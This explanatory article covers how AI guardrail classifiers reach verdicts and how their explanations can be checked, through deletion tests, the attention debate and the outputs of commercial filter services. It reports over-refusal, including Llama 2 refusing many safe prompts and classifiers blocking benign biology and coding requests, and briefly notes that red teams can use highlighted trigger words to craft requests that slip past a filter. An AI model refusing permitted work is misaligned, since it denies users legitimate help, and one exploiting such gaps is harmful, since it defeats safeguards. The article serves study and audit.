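# Tracing guardrail verdicts to text spans and policy categories, for audit and appeal

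## What does a guardrail decide, and what can it say about its reasons?

A guardrail is software, separate from the AI model it protects, that screens the model's inputs, outputs, or attempted actions and can block them. Some guardrails are lists of rules, but most current ones are themselves machine-learning models, also called filters or guard models. A guardrail's verdict is its decision on one item, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

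Companies put guardrails around chatbots and coding assistants because the main model sometimes complies with requests it should decline, and because they can change a separate filter without retraining that model. The usual design goes back to *Llama Guard* (2023), in which Meta's researchers listed forbidden categories in one language model's instructions and had it judge another model's prompts and responses. *Defensive M2S* (2026) calls language-model guards the dominant approach. Few of them explain their judgments. Only three of the 18 guard models in the benchmark *TRACE* (2026) did so.

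### From a request to a verdict

A programmer might ask a chatbot, "How do I kill a Python process that won't stop?" Here "kill" is the ordinary technical word for ending a process, which is a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test prompts for over-cautious language models, compares "kill a Python process" with "kill a person" to see whether a model can tell them apart.

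An input filter first turns the question into a number, the score. A higher score means that the text looks more like the harmful examples from the filter's training. Suppose the score is 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operator has set the guardrail to block anything above a threshold of 0.5. The verdict is then "unsafe", and the programmer gets a notice instead of an answer. Unless the developers have checked the scale against real cases, the score is not a probability of harm, so 0.72 does not mean that 72 in 100 such questions are dangerous.

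If the question had scored 0.41, it would have gone on to the main model, and a second classifier would have inspected the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a filter for answers, notes that if an answer is checked only once it is complete, the user may already have read it. Some filters therefore score the answer as it appears. *FreoStream* (2026) defines this formally. For each new token (a word or piece of a word), the guard takes in the user's request and everything the model has written so far, then returns a judgment, safe or unsafe, and an action, continue or block. In that definition, an unsafe judgment always stops the text. *PGuard* (2026) lets the operator choose whether a flag interrupts the answer, steers it, or only goes into a report. Such a system can therefore log fewer blocks than "unsafe" verdicts.

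The operator also chooses the threshold, and moving it can change the verdict on the same text. *ReGA* (2025), a safeguard built on a model's internal representations, offers two rules for setting it. One picks the threshold that most accurately sorts a labelled set of safe and harmful texts. The other sets the threshold so that every safe text in the set passes. (ReGA's own scale is reversed, so high scores mean safe.) If the labelled set had contained the Python question, the second rule would have raised the threshold in the example to at least 0.72, and every harmful request with a lower score would also have passed.

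Alibaba's Qwen team gives operators a similar freedom with the guard models in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). These have a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team measured the effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops with both missed harm and false alarms. On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the version with 4 billion parameters scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On an OpenAI test set with more permissive labels, it scored 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. Within each set, the model and the texts were the same in both modes, and which mode scored higher depended on the policy behind the labels.

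Operators sometimes set a guardrail's boundary where they know it will catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity classifiers around its Claude Fable 5 model. The company deliberately made them trigger on requests it considered likely benign, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Its biology safeguards were even broader and blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which in its own testing cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. A false positive, meaning a harmless item that a guardrail blocks, can therefore result from a misreading of the text or from a margin the operator chose deliberately, and marking words in the text does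 not show which.

### Guardrail blocks and trained refusals

Developers also train the main model to decline dangerous requests. In a trained refusal, the model writes an ordinary reply saying that it cannot help. A user may see no difference between this and a classifier block. Anthropic notes that people experience its classifiers' safety margin as the model refusing to respond. Its developer documentation, in *Handle streaming refusals*, lists classifier blocks separately from refusals that the model generates as standard text.

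A guardrail block comes from a separate classifier with an input, a score and a threshold, and anyone with access can change a word and run it again. In a trained refusal, the same model produces both the decision to decline and the reason given for it, in the same stream of text. Researchers can study why models refuse, but they have no separate verdict to trace. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) criticize safety that relies only on the main model's training, partly because it is opaque.

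It also affects which evidence counts. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of their 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. They attributed this to oversensitivity to certain words. These rates measure a model's own refusals, so they can't be used as the error rate of any guardrail, but guardrails can have the same weakness. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard that relies on keywords will turn away harmless users. The Qwen team tried to prevent this by training its guard on matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that it would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger.

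### Kinds of guard model

The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts guardrails by method into rules, trained classifiers and language models. It treats explainability as a separate property on which guardrails differ. Four designs matter for explaining verdicts.

The type of guardrail that takes the least compute is a small encoder, a network that reads the whole text at once and represents each word in its context as a list of numbers. A thin output layer turns these numbers into the score. Islam and Surdeanu's guard, LEG, is a small encoder that comes in sizes from 22 million to 304 million parameters, while many language-model guards have 7 or 8 billion. LEG has a second output layer that labels individual words as evidence. Several other methods find the responsible words by running the guard many times on altered copies of the text, which is quick with a model this small.

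A generative guard is a language model that receives the policy and the conversation and writes its verdict as text. The generative version of Qwen3Guard produces a severity label and a category. When it judges a response, it also adds a line on whether that response was a refusal. An operator who wants a score can use the probability the model assigned to the word "unsafe".

Streaming guards judge a response token by token, but the token where a guard stops may not be what made the response unsafe. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a response only after two unsafe tokens in a row, a rule its team added to suppress stray alarms. *SentGuard* (2026) argues for checking whole sentences instead, because single tokens carry too little meaning and unsafe content often builds up gradually. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that the harmful responses in typical training data almost all start out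 harmful, which means that a guard can get good scores by looking only at the prompt. Such a guard would still stop at some word in the response, even though something in the prompt triggered the verdict.

Reasoning guards work through the policy in writing before they decide. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that takes a developer's policy and the content to check, then produces a chain of thought (a written series of intermediate steps) followed by a decision. Writing out the steps takes longer, so operators may keep reasoning guards for hard cases. PGuard's makers describe a cascade in which a fast guard scores all traffic and passes only flagged items to a reasoning guard. The written reason comes from the reasoning guard and doesn't explain why the fast guard flagged the item.

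### Category, span and rationale

The three main things a guardrail can return besides its verdict are categories, text spans and an explanation. *Types*, a documentation page for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, describes a single output format with fields for all three, alongside the verdict and the score. Many guards leave most of the fields empty, which the format allows.

A category is the part of the written policy that the item supposedly violates. For the Python question, the label might be "violence", or "hacking" if the filter mistook the question for an attempt to sabotage someone else's computer. A developer would repair these two errors differently, so even a one-word label helps narrow down the problem. But the label doesn't identify any part of the text, so the programmer can't tell from it what to rephrase.

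A span is a continuous stretch of text, from one word to a whole conversation turn, marked as evidence for the verdict. The obvious candidate here is "kill", which in the any-guardrail format would be a span starting at character 9, counting from zero. A longer span, "kill a Python process", would show a reader at once that the block was a mistake, which the single word would not. But the longer span might hide that the filter reacted to "kill" and ignored the next three words, which make it harmless.

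A rationale is a reason in ordinary language, written before or after the verdict. For the example, it might read, "The user asks for a method of killing, which the violence policy prohibits." It connects the words to the policy, which neither a category nor a span does alone, so it is the easiest of the three to argue with. Here, an appeal could point out that the Qwen policy defines its violent category around instructions for committing acts of violence, which don't include instructions for ending a program.

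The programmer could receive the category "violence", the span "kill" and the sentence about killing, all consistent with one another, and the block would still be wrong. Together they might accurately explain the error, if "kill" really did push the score to 0.72. Or "won't stop" might have raised the score more, and the sentence about killing might just be what a language model tends to write when asked to justify a block. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what drove the verdict, and "plausibility" for how convincing people find it. Telling a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one requires experiments on the filter. Policy correctness is a separate question of whether the stated reason applies the written policy properly, and someone has to read the policy to judge that.

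### Who wants the explanation

A developer who sees the Python block wants to know what to fix. If "kill" triggers the filter in any harmless sentence, the fix is probably more training examples like the bomb and the cake. If the policy text never mentions software, someone should rewrite it. If the score is just above the threshold, the threshold may be the problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists coarse categories among the obstacles to this kind of diagnosis, because a label that covers half of all blocks does little to explain any one of them.

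Red teams, which attack a system to find its gaps before others do, can use the same block to look for requests the guardrail would miss. If one word accounts for most of the 0.72, a request for real violence that avoids the word may score below 0.5. Red teams also need to know how far a gap extends. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that unlock one specific behaviour from universal ones that unlock a whole class, and a marked word or two may suggest which kind a tester has found. This work is closely tied to the developer's, as Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

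The blocked user wants to know only whether the block was a mistake, what to change, and whether anyone can reverse it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* answers the question "Why was my API request blocked?" by explaining that the filters matched patterns associated with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that false positives can occur. This gives the user a category but doesn't identify the words that triggered the block.

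Overseers, who may be a company's own safety reviewers, outside auditors or a regulator, usually care about the whole record rather than a single request. Islam and Surdeanu name reviewers and auditors among those who may have to check a block against organisational policy, ethical guidelines or the law. Overseers want to know whether the filter applies the written policy consistently and, where it blocked the model's own outputs or actions, what the model was trying to do. One Python question misfiled under "violence" matters little to them, but a thousand would make a coding assistant look dangerous.

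## How can one tell whether an explanation of a verdict is right?

If the filter blocked the Python question only because it contained the word "kill", an explanation that marks "kill" is faithful, and it shows that the block was a mistake.

Now suppose the guardrail marks "process that won't stop" instead, and adds that the user may be trying to shut down software on someone else's machine, which the policy on cyber misuse prohibits. Many readers would find this explanation more plausible. A hurried reviewer might uphold the block, and a developer might rewrite the cyber policy while the filter went on rejecting every harmless "kill". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a similar danger in court, where a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful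 explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

Policy correctness is another separate question. A bank's written policy might forbid its internal assistant to help anyone stop a running process, because the bank's servers handle payments. If a filter there blocks a question about how to "kill" a process, the block is correct, and a note citing the rule applies the policy correctly, even if the filter never learned the rule and reacted only to the word "kill". The fault would become apparent when an employee asked how to "end" a process and got an answer.

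People can judge plausibility and policy correctness directly, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they cannot judge faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation and so do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

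### Deleting the marked words

The usual experiment for faithfulness is the deletion test: remove the marked words, score the text again, and see how far the score falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned it into two standard measures. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, among them film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people have marked the evidence for each label. If f(x) is the score a guard gives to a text x, the measures are:

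comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the marked words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(marked words alone)

With invented scores for the Python question, the test might run like this:

| Text given to the filter | Score |
|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process that won't stop? | 0.72 |
| How do I a Python process that won't stop? | 0.08 |
| kill | 0.60 |
| How do I kill a Python? | 0.80 |

For the explanation that marks "kill", comprehensiveness is 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64, so removing the word eliminates nearly the whole score. Sufficiency is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, so the word alone scores almost as high as the full question. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The name "sufficiency" is confusing because lower is better, and some later papers reverse the sign.) Here the two numbers also reveal a flaw in the filter, since the other nine words make the question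 harmless but hardly affect the score.

The last row tests the explanation that marked "process that won't stop". Without those words, the question seems to be about a snake and the score rises, giving a comprehensiveness of −0.08. DeYoung and colleagues note that a negative value is hard to reconcile with the claim that the marked words caused the verdict. The row also shows a weakness of the method, since the deletion changed the question's meaning.

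Deletion can also miss evidence that occurs twice. In "How do I kill or terminate this process?", a filter might react to either verb, so deleting one changes little and each seems unimportant. Highlighting assumes that parts of a text contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. Deleting larger groups of words helps somewhat. When a method ranks every word instead of marking a few, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the drops.

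Some studies count how often the verdict flips from unsafe to safe. A flip is easier to explain to a user than a drop of 0.64, but it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a flip, while the much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.55 does not.

None of these figures cleanly separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation will pass a strict test, because every explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong about some inputs. They would rather have researchers establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of text. For a guard, a method might prove much less faithful on long conversations than on short questions.

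### What to compare a deletion with

A drop in the score means little unless one knows how much other deletions would lower it. On ERASER's fact-checking dataset, deleting the words that one common method ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.034 for random words.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, ran a deletion test with several such comparisons. They built a model called MTAG-Probe, which judges whether a long conversation has turned unsafe and scores each of the user's words as evidence. In 182 conversations labelled unsafe, they deleted the top-scoring 15% of the user's words and reran the model. Its verdict flipped to safe in 48.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% when they deleted the same number of words at random. Most of the effect therefore came from which words they deleted rather than from the damage to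 the text.

Random deletion sometimes has a larger effect. In another experiment, Subramanian and colleagues had the main model regenerate its later replies after each deletion. Removing the words MTAG-Probe picked made 84.3% of the unsafe final replies safe, while removing random words made 49.5% of them safe.

A stricter comparison deletes the same number of stretches, of the same lengths, from the same messages, but at different positions. This flipped 44.0% of the verdicts, compared with 48.4% for the words MTAG-Probe had picked. Deleting 20% of the words shrank the gap to 0.3 points. MTAG-Probe had mostly found the right messages, and its choice of words within them added little. A user who saw a few words highlighted in red would probably assume the explanation was more precise than it is.

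Another control deletes words that merely look suspicious. Subramanian and colleagues compiled a list of 113 terms, 27 word beginnings and 41 phrases associated with attacks and harm. Deleting the words ranked highest by that list flipped only 1.1% of verdicts. When they instead barred MTAG-Probe from deleting anything on the list, 46.2% of verdicts still flipped, so its explanations were not just a collection of alarming vocabulary. This control requires texts in which the alarming word and the decisive word differ. In the Python question both are "kill", so a highlighter that always marked that word would have passed.

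Many published tests lack these comparisons. For instance, Islam and Surdeanu call the explanations of their guard LEG faithful because it missed more unsafe prompts when they masked the marked words. But they did not mask random words to see how much of that increase would come from masking any words at all.

Finally, a method should leave harmless texts unmarked. Any evidence it marks in them is a false attribution, which a deletion test on unsafe texts cannot reveal. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on 587 harmless conversations full of safety-related language. MTAG-Probe marked at least one message in 42.2% of them, and a simple word list did so in 37.1%. Given the margin of error, MTAG-Probe was no better than the list, and possibly worse. Language models asked to point out the evidence did far worse. The model that had taken part in the conversation marked something in 93.9% of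 cases, and a separate safety judge did so in 81.6%.

Operators can easily fix part of this problem by showing highlights only after a block. MTAG-Probe's detector classified only 120 of the 587 conversations as unsafe, but its evidence scores marked something in 248. The scores therefore marked evidence in at least 128 conversations that the detector had not classified as unsafe, and this rule would hide those highlights.

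False attribution is also easy to confuse with unfaithfulness. When a filter wrongly blocks the Python question because of the word "kill", a faithful explanation should mark that word, even though doing so counts as a false attribution because the question contains no evidence of harm. A benchmark that penalizes every highlight on harmless texts therefore penalizes explanations that correctly show why a text was wrongly blocked. When the guard lets a harmless text through, any highlight is a mistake by either standard, so researchers should report results for blocked and allowed harmless texts separately.

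### Texts with holes and gamed scores

Deleting "kill" leaves "How do I a Python process that won't stop?", which no one would type, and the filter's training data may have contained nothing like it. The score may have fallen to 0.08 because "kill" had raised it, or because the filter gives low scores to broken sentences. A message containing only "kill" is equally odd.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reviews two proposed repairs. Hooker and colleagues also delete the supposedly important parts from the training data, then retrain the model and test the retrained model. But this explains the retrained model rather than the original. Hase and colleagues add randomly masked copies of the texts to the training data from the start, so that texts with gaps are not unusual inputs. A developer can do this when training a new guard, but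 an outside auditor has to test the guard as it is.

The random control answers only part of the objection. Random deletions also leave gaps, but losing the main verb damages a sentence more than losing "a". Subramanian and colleagues also tried overwriting the chosen words with spaces instead of deleting them, and 50.0% of verdicts flipped, close to the original 48.4%. The result therefore did not depend on which of the two methods they used, but both leave a gap in the sentence. Substituting a word that keeps the sentence fluent avoids this problem. If "How do I end a Python process that won't stop?" scored 0.10, that would be stronger evidence than any deletion that "kill" caused the verdict. The tester has to choose the substitute carefully, because "murder" would give a different result.

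Hsia and colleagues showed how much the holes matter by exploiting them. They put a wrapper around a text classifier and trained it to distinguish original texts from the marked words alone and from texts with the marked words missing. For original texts, the wrapper passed on the classifier's usual output. It reported a confidence of 1 in the predicted label for the marked words alone, and 0 for texts missing those words. Around the Python filter, such a wrapper would still give the question 0.72, but it would give "kill" 1.0 and the remainder 0. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.64 to 0.72, the highest possible value for this question, and sufficiency would improve from 0.12 to −0.28, even though the filter would block the same questions and give the same explanations.

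In their experiment on film reviews, the wrapper raised one explanation method's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy. It even raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the best genuine method without a wrapper. They conclude that these measures are unfit as benchmarks.

Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a rival measure meant to prevent such tricks. EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on texts with random gaps, to check whether the marked words alone point to the right label. They marked the words most typical of whatever label the classifier had predicted. With ten such words per review, the checking model was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to pass against the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. A guard could do the same by marking stock words like "bomb" and "hack" after every block.

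These experiments used BERT, a small encoder of the general kind that some guards are built on, to sort reviews and answer questions. They show that a high score can be faked, but not that any guard's maker has done so. The risk is greatest when a developer trains a guard towards the measure or a customer chooses a guard by its score. The risk is lower when an auditor runs the test unannounced on a finished guard, and lower still if the auditor uses fluent replacements, because the wrapper works by detecting broken text.

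### Why attention weights are not enough

Many language models compute attention weights, which determine how much each word's representation contributes to the next step of the calculation. The model already computes these weights for every verdict, so a developer can easily display them as highlights. Researchers have disputed whether they explain anything since Jain and Wallace (2019) tested them in *Attention is not Explanation*.

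Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other ways of ranking words: how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word, and how far it moves when the word is deleted. On film reviews the correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. On posts about baseball and hockey, they were between 0.05 and 0.14. Jain and Wallace then changed the weights by hand. In one negative review, the model had given the most weight to "waste", a plausible reason for the verdict, but they found another set of weights that stressed "was" and left the prediction the same. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible. They thought the likely explanation was that the networks they studied, which read a text in sequence, blend each word with its neighbours before attention is applied, so a large weight at the position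 of "waste" applies to a mixture of words. In a simpler model without this blending, the 0.37 correlation rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, and that weights set by hand for a single text do not belong to any actual model, because a model learns the parts that produce its weights together with everything else. They therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions with attention as different as possible. These models succeeded, but their weights differed less from the original weights than the hand-set ones had. The researchers then gave both the original weights and the trained alternatives to a simple model that reads each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905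 with the original weights, 0.863 with all words weighted equally, and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights did contain information about which words matter.

They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone looking for a single faithful account should be wary of attention. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the debate unlikely to end soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and still rejected attention as an explanation after studies with human participants. But those studies measured trust and reliance, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue are not evidence about faithfulness.

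Both 2019 papers mainly studied an older kind of network, so their numbers don't apply to present-day guards. But an operator doesn't need to settle the debate, because a deletion test can check attention weights like any other highlights. DeYoung and colleagues ran this test on five datasets with models built on BERT. On all five, attention was less comprehensive than a method based on small changes to the words, which was less comprehensive than LIME, a method that scores many altered copies of the text.

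### Comparing highlights with human markings

Checking whether a guard marks the same words as a person is a simpler but imperfect substitute for the checks above. Researchers usually measure the overlap. If a guard marks "kill" and a person marks "kill a Python process", they share one word out of four, an overlap of 0.25. ERASER requires more than 0.5 for a match, so it would count this as a miss. Scoring word by word gives partial credit, with an F1 score of 0.4. Disagreements about where a phrase ends are common. Islam and Surdeanu had one expert mark 150 prompts and found only moderate agreement with the labels they had used to train LEG, largely because the labels stopped at "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

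A more serious limitation is that people mark what ought to matter, which may not be what the model used. DeYoung and colleagues found that attention often matched human markings better than LIME did, even where deleting its top words had less effect on the model's output. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with the markings and LIME scored 0.280, but attention scored lower on comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of deleting those words (0.129 against 0.187). The contrast was sharper on reports of clinical trials, where attention agreed with the markings far better than any other method, yet deleting its top words changed the output by practically nothing. That may be partly because the model was poor at its task, but a reader shown those highlights could not have known that the highlighted words had so little effect.

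Subramanian and colleagues' results have a similar gap. Two people independently marked the messages they considered essential in each conversation. Where both judged the conversation at least partly unsafe, MTAG-Probe's highlights overlapped with at least one message marked by each person in 99.1% of cases. Yet deleting the highlights flipped MTAG-Probe's verdict in fewer than half of the test conversations. Some of the other verdicts may have held because the evidence was repeated elsewhere or because the score started far above the threshold. Even so, near-perfect agreement with people did not mean that the highlighted words were necessary for the verdict.

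When a block is a mistake, agreement with human markings can be misleading. A person asked to mark the dangerous words in the Python question would mark none, so a guard that correctly reported "kill" as the trigger would score zero. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human markings to test faithfulness because a good method has to explain a model's errors as well as its successes.

Human readers are still needed to judge whether a verdict was correct, and they should do so before they see the guard's explanation, as Subramanian and colleagues' annotators did. Of the 182 test conversations that automated labelling had marked unsafe, 117 were at least partly unsafe according to both annotators, and 48 according to neither. Labelling errors like these distort any measure that treats the labels as the truth about which texts are harmful, but they do not affect a deletion test, which measures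 only what moved the guard's score.

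## What does a category label tell, and when does it mislead?

Most deployed guardrails do not mark the words that led to a verdict, so someone who asks why a request was blocked usually gets only a category, such as "violence", or no explanation. A deletion test cannot check a category alone, because there are no marked words to delete. How much the category explains depends largely on how the guardrail produced it.

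### How guards assign categories

In one common design, every category has its own score. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier of this kind with seven categories, C1 to C7. Each category fires at its own score threshold, 0.5 by default, so an operator can make the guard stricter about one category without retraining it or affecting the others. The guard derives its verdict from the categories, printing "safe" if none fires. Otherwise it prints "unsafe" with the codes and scores of only the categories that fired, highest first.

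Meta's Llama Guard is a generative guardrail model that writes "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it writes a category code such as S1, which *Types* lists as "Violent Crimes". The model generates this code as text, so no separate score has to cross a threshold.

Microsoft's filters for models on its Azure cloud also give a text a severity level (safe, low, medium or high) in each of four main harm categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm). The "safe" level lets the filter record violent vocabulary without marking the text as harmful. Microsoft's example is "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!", and the question about killing a Python process should get the same level.

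The guard's maker chooses the categories in all these designs. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead trained guards to apply rules written by the customer. The guard receives a policy of 1 to 100 rules, each with an identifier, and a record of what an AI agent did, including its requests to outside tools and their results. It writes a short analysis, then lists the identifiers of all the rules the agent broke, or "NR" if the agent broke none. An identifier has meaning only within its own policy, so rule 7 might protect customer data at one company and limit spending at another.

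Feng and colleagues reordered and renamed the rules in some training examples so that the guard would read them instead of memorizing them. In other examples, they changed either the policy or the agent's record and kept the other the same. A rule's wording matters because an agent that tries to send a file and fails breaks a rule against trying to send files but not a rule against sending them.

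The training also gave credit for partly correct lists. Suppose an agent broke rules 2, 5 and 9, and the guard names 2 and 5. The overlap is twice the number of shared rules divided by the lists' combined length, or 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. A second term, for the order of the rules, brings the reward to 0.5, minus a small penalty if the answer is long. The complete list would earn 1, and "NR" would earn −0.5. A reward based only on the verdict would have scored the complete and incomplete lists equally.

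### Near misses and added errors

Suppose a user writes, "After that call I wanted to punch the wall until my hand broke." A guard with separate category scores returns these:

| Category | Score | Threshold | Margin | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.41 | 0.40 | +0.01 | yes |
| Self-harm | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.12 | no |

A report that lists only the categories that fired will name violence. The operator might then send the user a warning about threats, when helpline information would have suited them better. The scores show that violence barely crossed its threshold and that self-harm scored almost as high. The label also depended on threshold settings that are independent of the message. With both thresholds at 0.35, the report would have named both categories, and with both at 0.45, the message would have passed.

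A violence score of 0.41 and a self-harm score of 0.38 are comparable only if the developers have checked both scales against real cases. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw no clear evidence that the word probabilities of guards like Llama Guard are calibrated, so they did not use them as scores in *GuardSet-X*, a benchmark of 19 guards. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free filtering service, also warns that customers may need to readjust any policy based on category scores when the model is upgraded. Such an upgrade could easily erase a margin of 0.01.

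False positives also add up when a policy is split into more categories. Suppose a guard has ten categories, and each wrongly fires on 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others. A harmless text passes only if none of the ten fires, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. The guard therefore blocks about 9.6% of harmless texts, even though each category has an error rate of only 1% when tested alone. Keeping the total at 1% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per category.

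More than 95% of the wrongly blocked texts in this example trigger exactly one category, so a single label is no sign that a block was right. Real categories are not independent, because a word like "kill" may raise the scores for violence, threats and self-harm together. The combined rate of wrong blocks could be anywhere from 1%, if all ten categories made their mistakes on the same texts, to 10%, if their mistakes never overlapped, so an operator has to measure it directly.

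### What four services return

When a classifier stops a request to one of Anthropic's recent Claude models, the response contains a field called stop_details. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, this field gives a category and a one-sentence explanation, but no score or text span. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a catch-all for other harms. In the sample response, the category is "cyber" and the explanation adds nothing to it: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The category and explanation are both null (empty) when a refusal fits no named category, and Anthropic describes null as a normal and permanent value.

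A narrow category can still help a developer find what triggered a refusal. For "reasoning_extraction", Anthropic lists the usual causes, such as a prompt that tells the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering, or an output format with a field named "reasoning". It adds that the wording may be in the system prompt or a tool description. The category is also some evidence of how far to trust the block. As of September 2026, when a request is refused before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, where it measures few false positives.

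For each of its four main categories, Microsoft returns the severity and a field showing whether the filter blocked the content. Operators can receive these annotations even when they have turned off blocking for a filter. Some optional detectors, such as the one for prompt attacks, can either report a finding and let the text through (annotate mode) or report it and block the text (filter mode). This lets operators test a filter on real traffic before it affects users.

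OpenAI's service returns an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes-or-no result and a score between 0 and 1. In OpenAI's sample result for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not, a near miss that the labels alone would hide. Another field shows whether each score applies to text or images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes this field as the type of input that triggered the category, but the sample also lists "image" for self-harm, which scored 0.001 and was not flagged, so it is safer to read the field as the type of input the model examined.

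Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a guardrail service called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) shows responses that give the category, a confidence level from none to high, the filter's strength and the action taken. By default, responses include only what the guardrail detected, but a customer can request the full output, which adds most of the categories that were not detected. In AWS's sample response for a blocked text, a forbidden topic is labeled "Cars", but the words about cars are not marked. The same response quotes the name "ZAID" because the detector for personal data reports the text it matched.

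In June 2026, AWS introduced a second interface that returns numerical scores and leaves customers to set the thresholds (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows exact character positions for personal data but only a score for violence or hate.

| Service | Strength of the finding | Location in the text |
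|---|---|---|
| Claude | not reported | none |
| Azure | severity, in four levels | character positions only for claims that the supplied documents may not support |
| OpenAI moderation | score from 0 to 1 | only "text" or "image" |
| Bedrock, ApplyGuardrail | confidence, in four levels | matched text for word lists, personal data and custom patterns |
| Bedrock, newer interface | score from 0 to 1 | character positions for personal data |

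None of the four services marks the words behind a finding of violence, hate or self-harm. They give a location mainly when the customer needs it to act, for example to mask a phone number, or when the filter works by matching. If a word list blocks a text, the matched word is known to be the cause without a deletion test. In the any-guardrail library, *Types* likewise reserves its span field for guards that produce spans, such as detectors of personal data.

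The services also use the same words for different things. "Violence, low" means mild content on Azure, but on Bedrock it means that the filter has little confidence in its finding. A Bedrock filter set to HIGH strength blocks even findings of LOW confidence, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, whereas an Azure threshold of "high" blocks only the most severe content. Microsoft lists "low" as the least restrictive threshold in its table, although that setting flags the most content. An auditor who compares logs from both services has to translate the settings first.

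### How often the category is right

A guard can block the right item for the wrong reason, so its verdict accuracy is only an upper limit on how often it gets both the verdict and the category right. Feng and colleagues measured verdict and category accuracy separately on 1,000 test cases, half of them with violations. The 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard model gave the right verdict in 89.5% of cases and exactly the right list of rules in 77.1%. For OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2, the figures were 76.1% and 52.7%.

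Even these figures overstate the accuracy of the attributions, because "NR" counts as an exact list whenever the agent broke no rule. The published rates imply that, of the 500 cases with violations, AdaGuard caught 411 and listed exactly the right rules in 287, or 70% of those it caught. GPT-5.2 caught more of them, 469, but listed exactly the right rules in only 235, about half. More than half of all the rules GPT-5.2 named were rules the agent had not broken.

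The gap between catching a violation and naming the right rule depends heavily on the policy. Feng and colleagues also used DynaBench, an older test set in which, judging by the published rates, each violation breaks exactly one rule. GPT-5.2 and AdaGuard each caught 200 violations there, but GPT-5.2 named the right rule in 199 of them and AdaGuard in 167. When several rules can apply at once, as they often do in a long company policy, a correct block is much weaker evidence that the model named the right rule. All of these results come from single runs, so small differences between models mean little.

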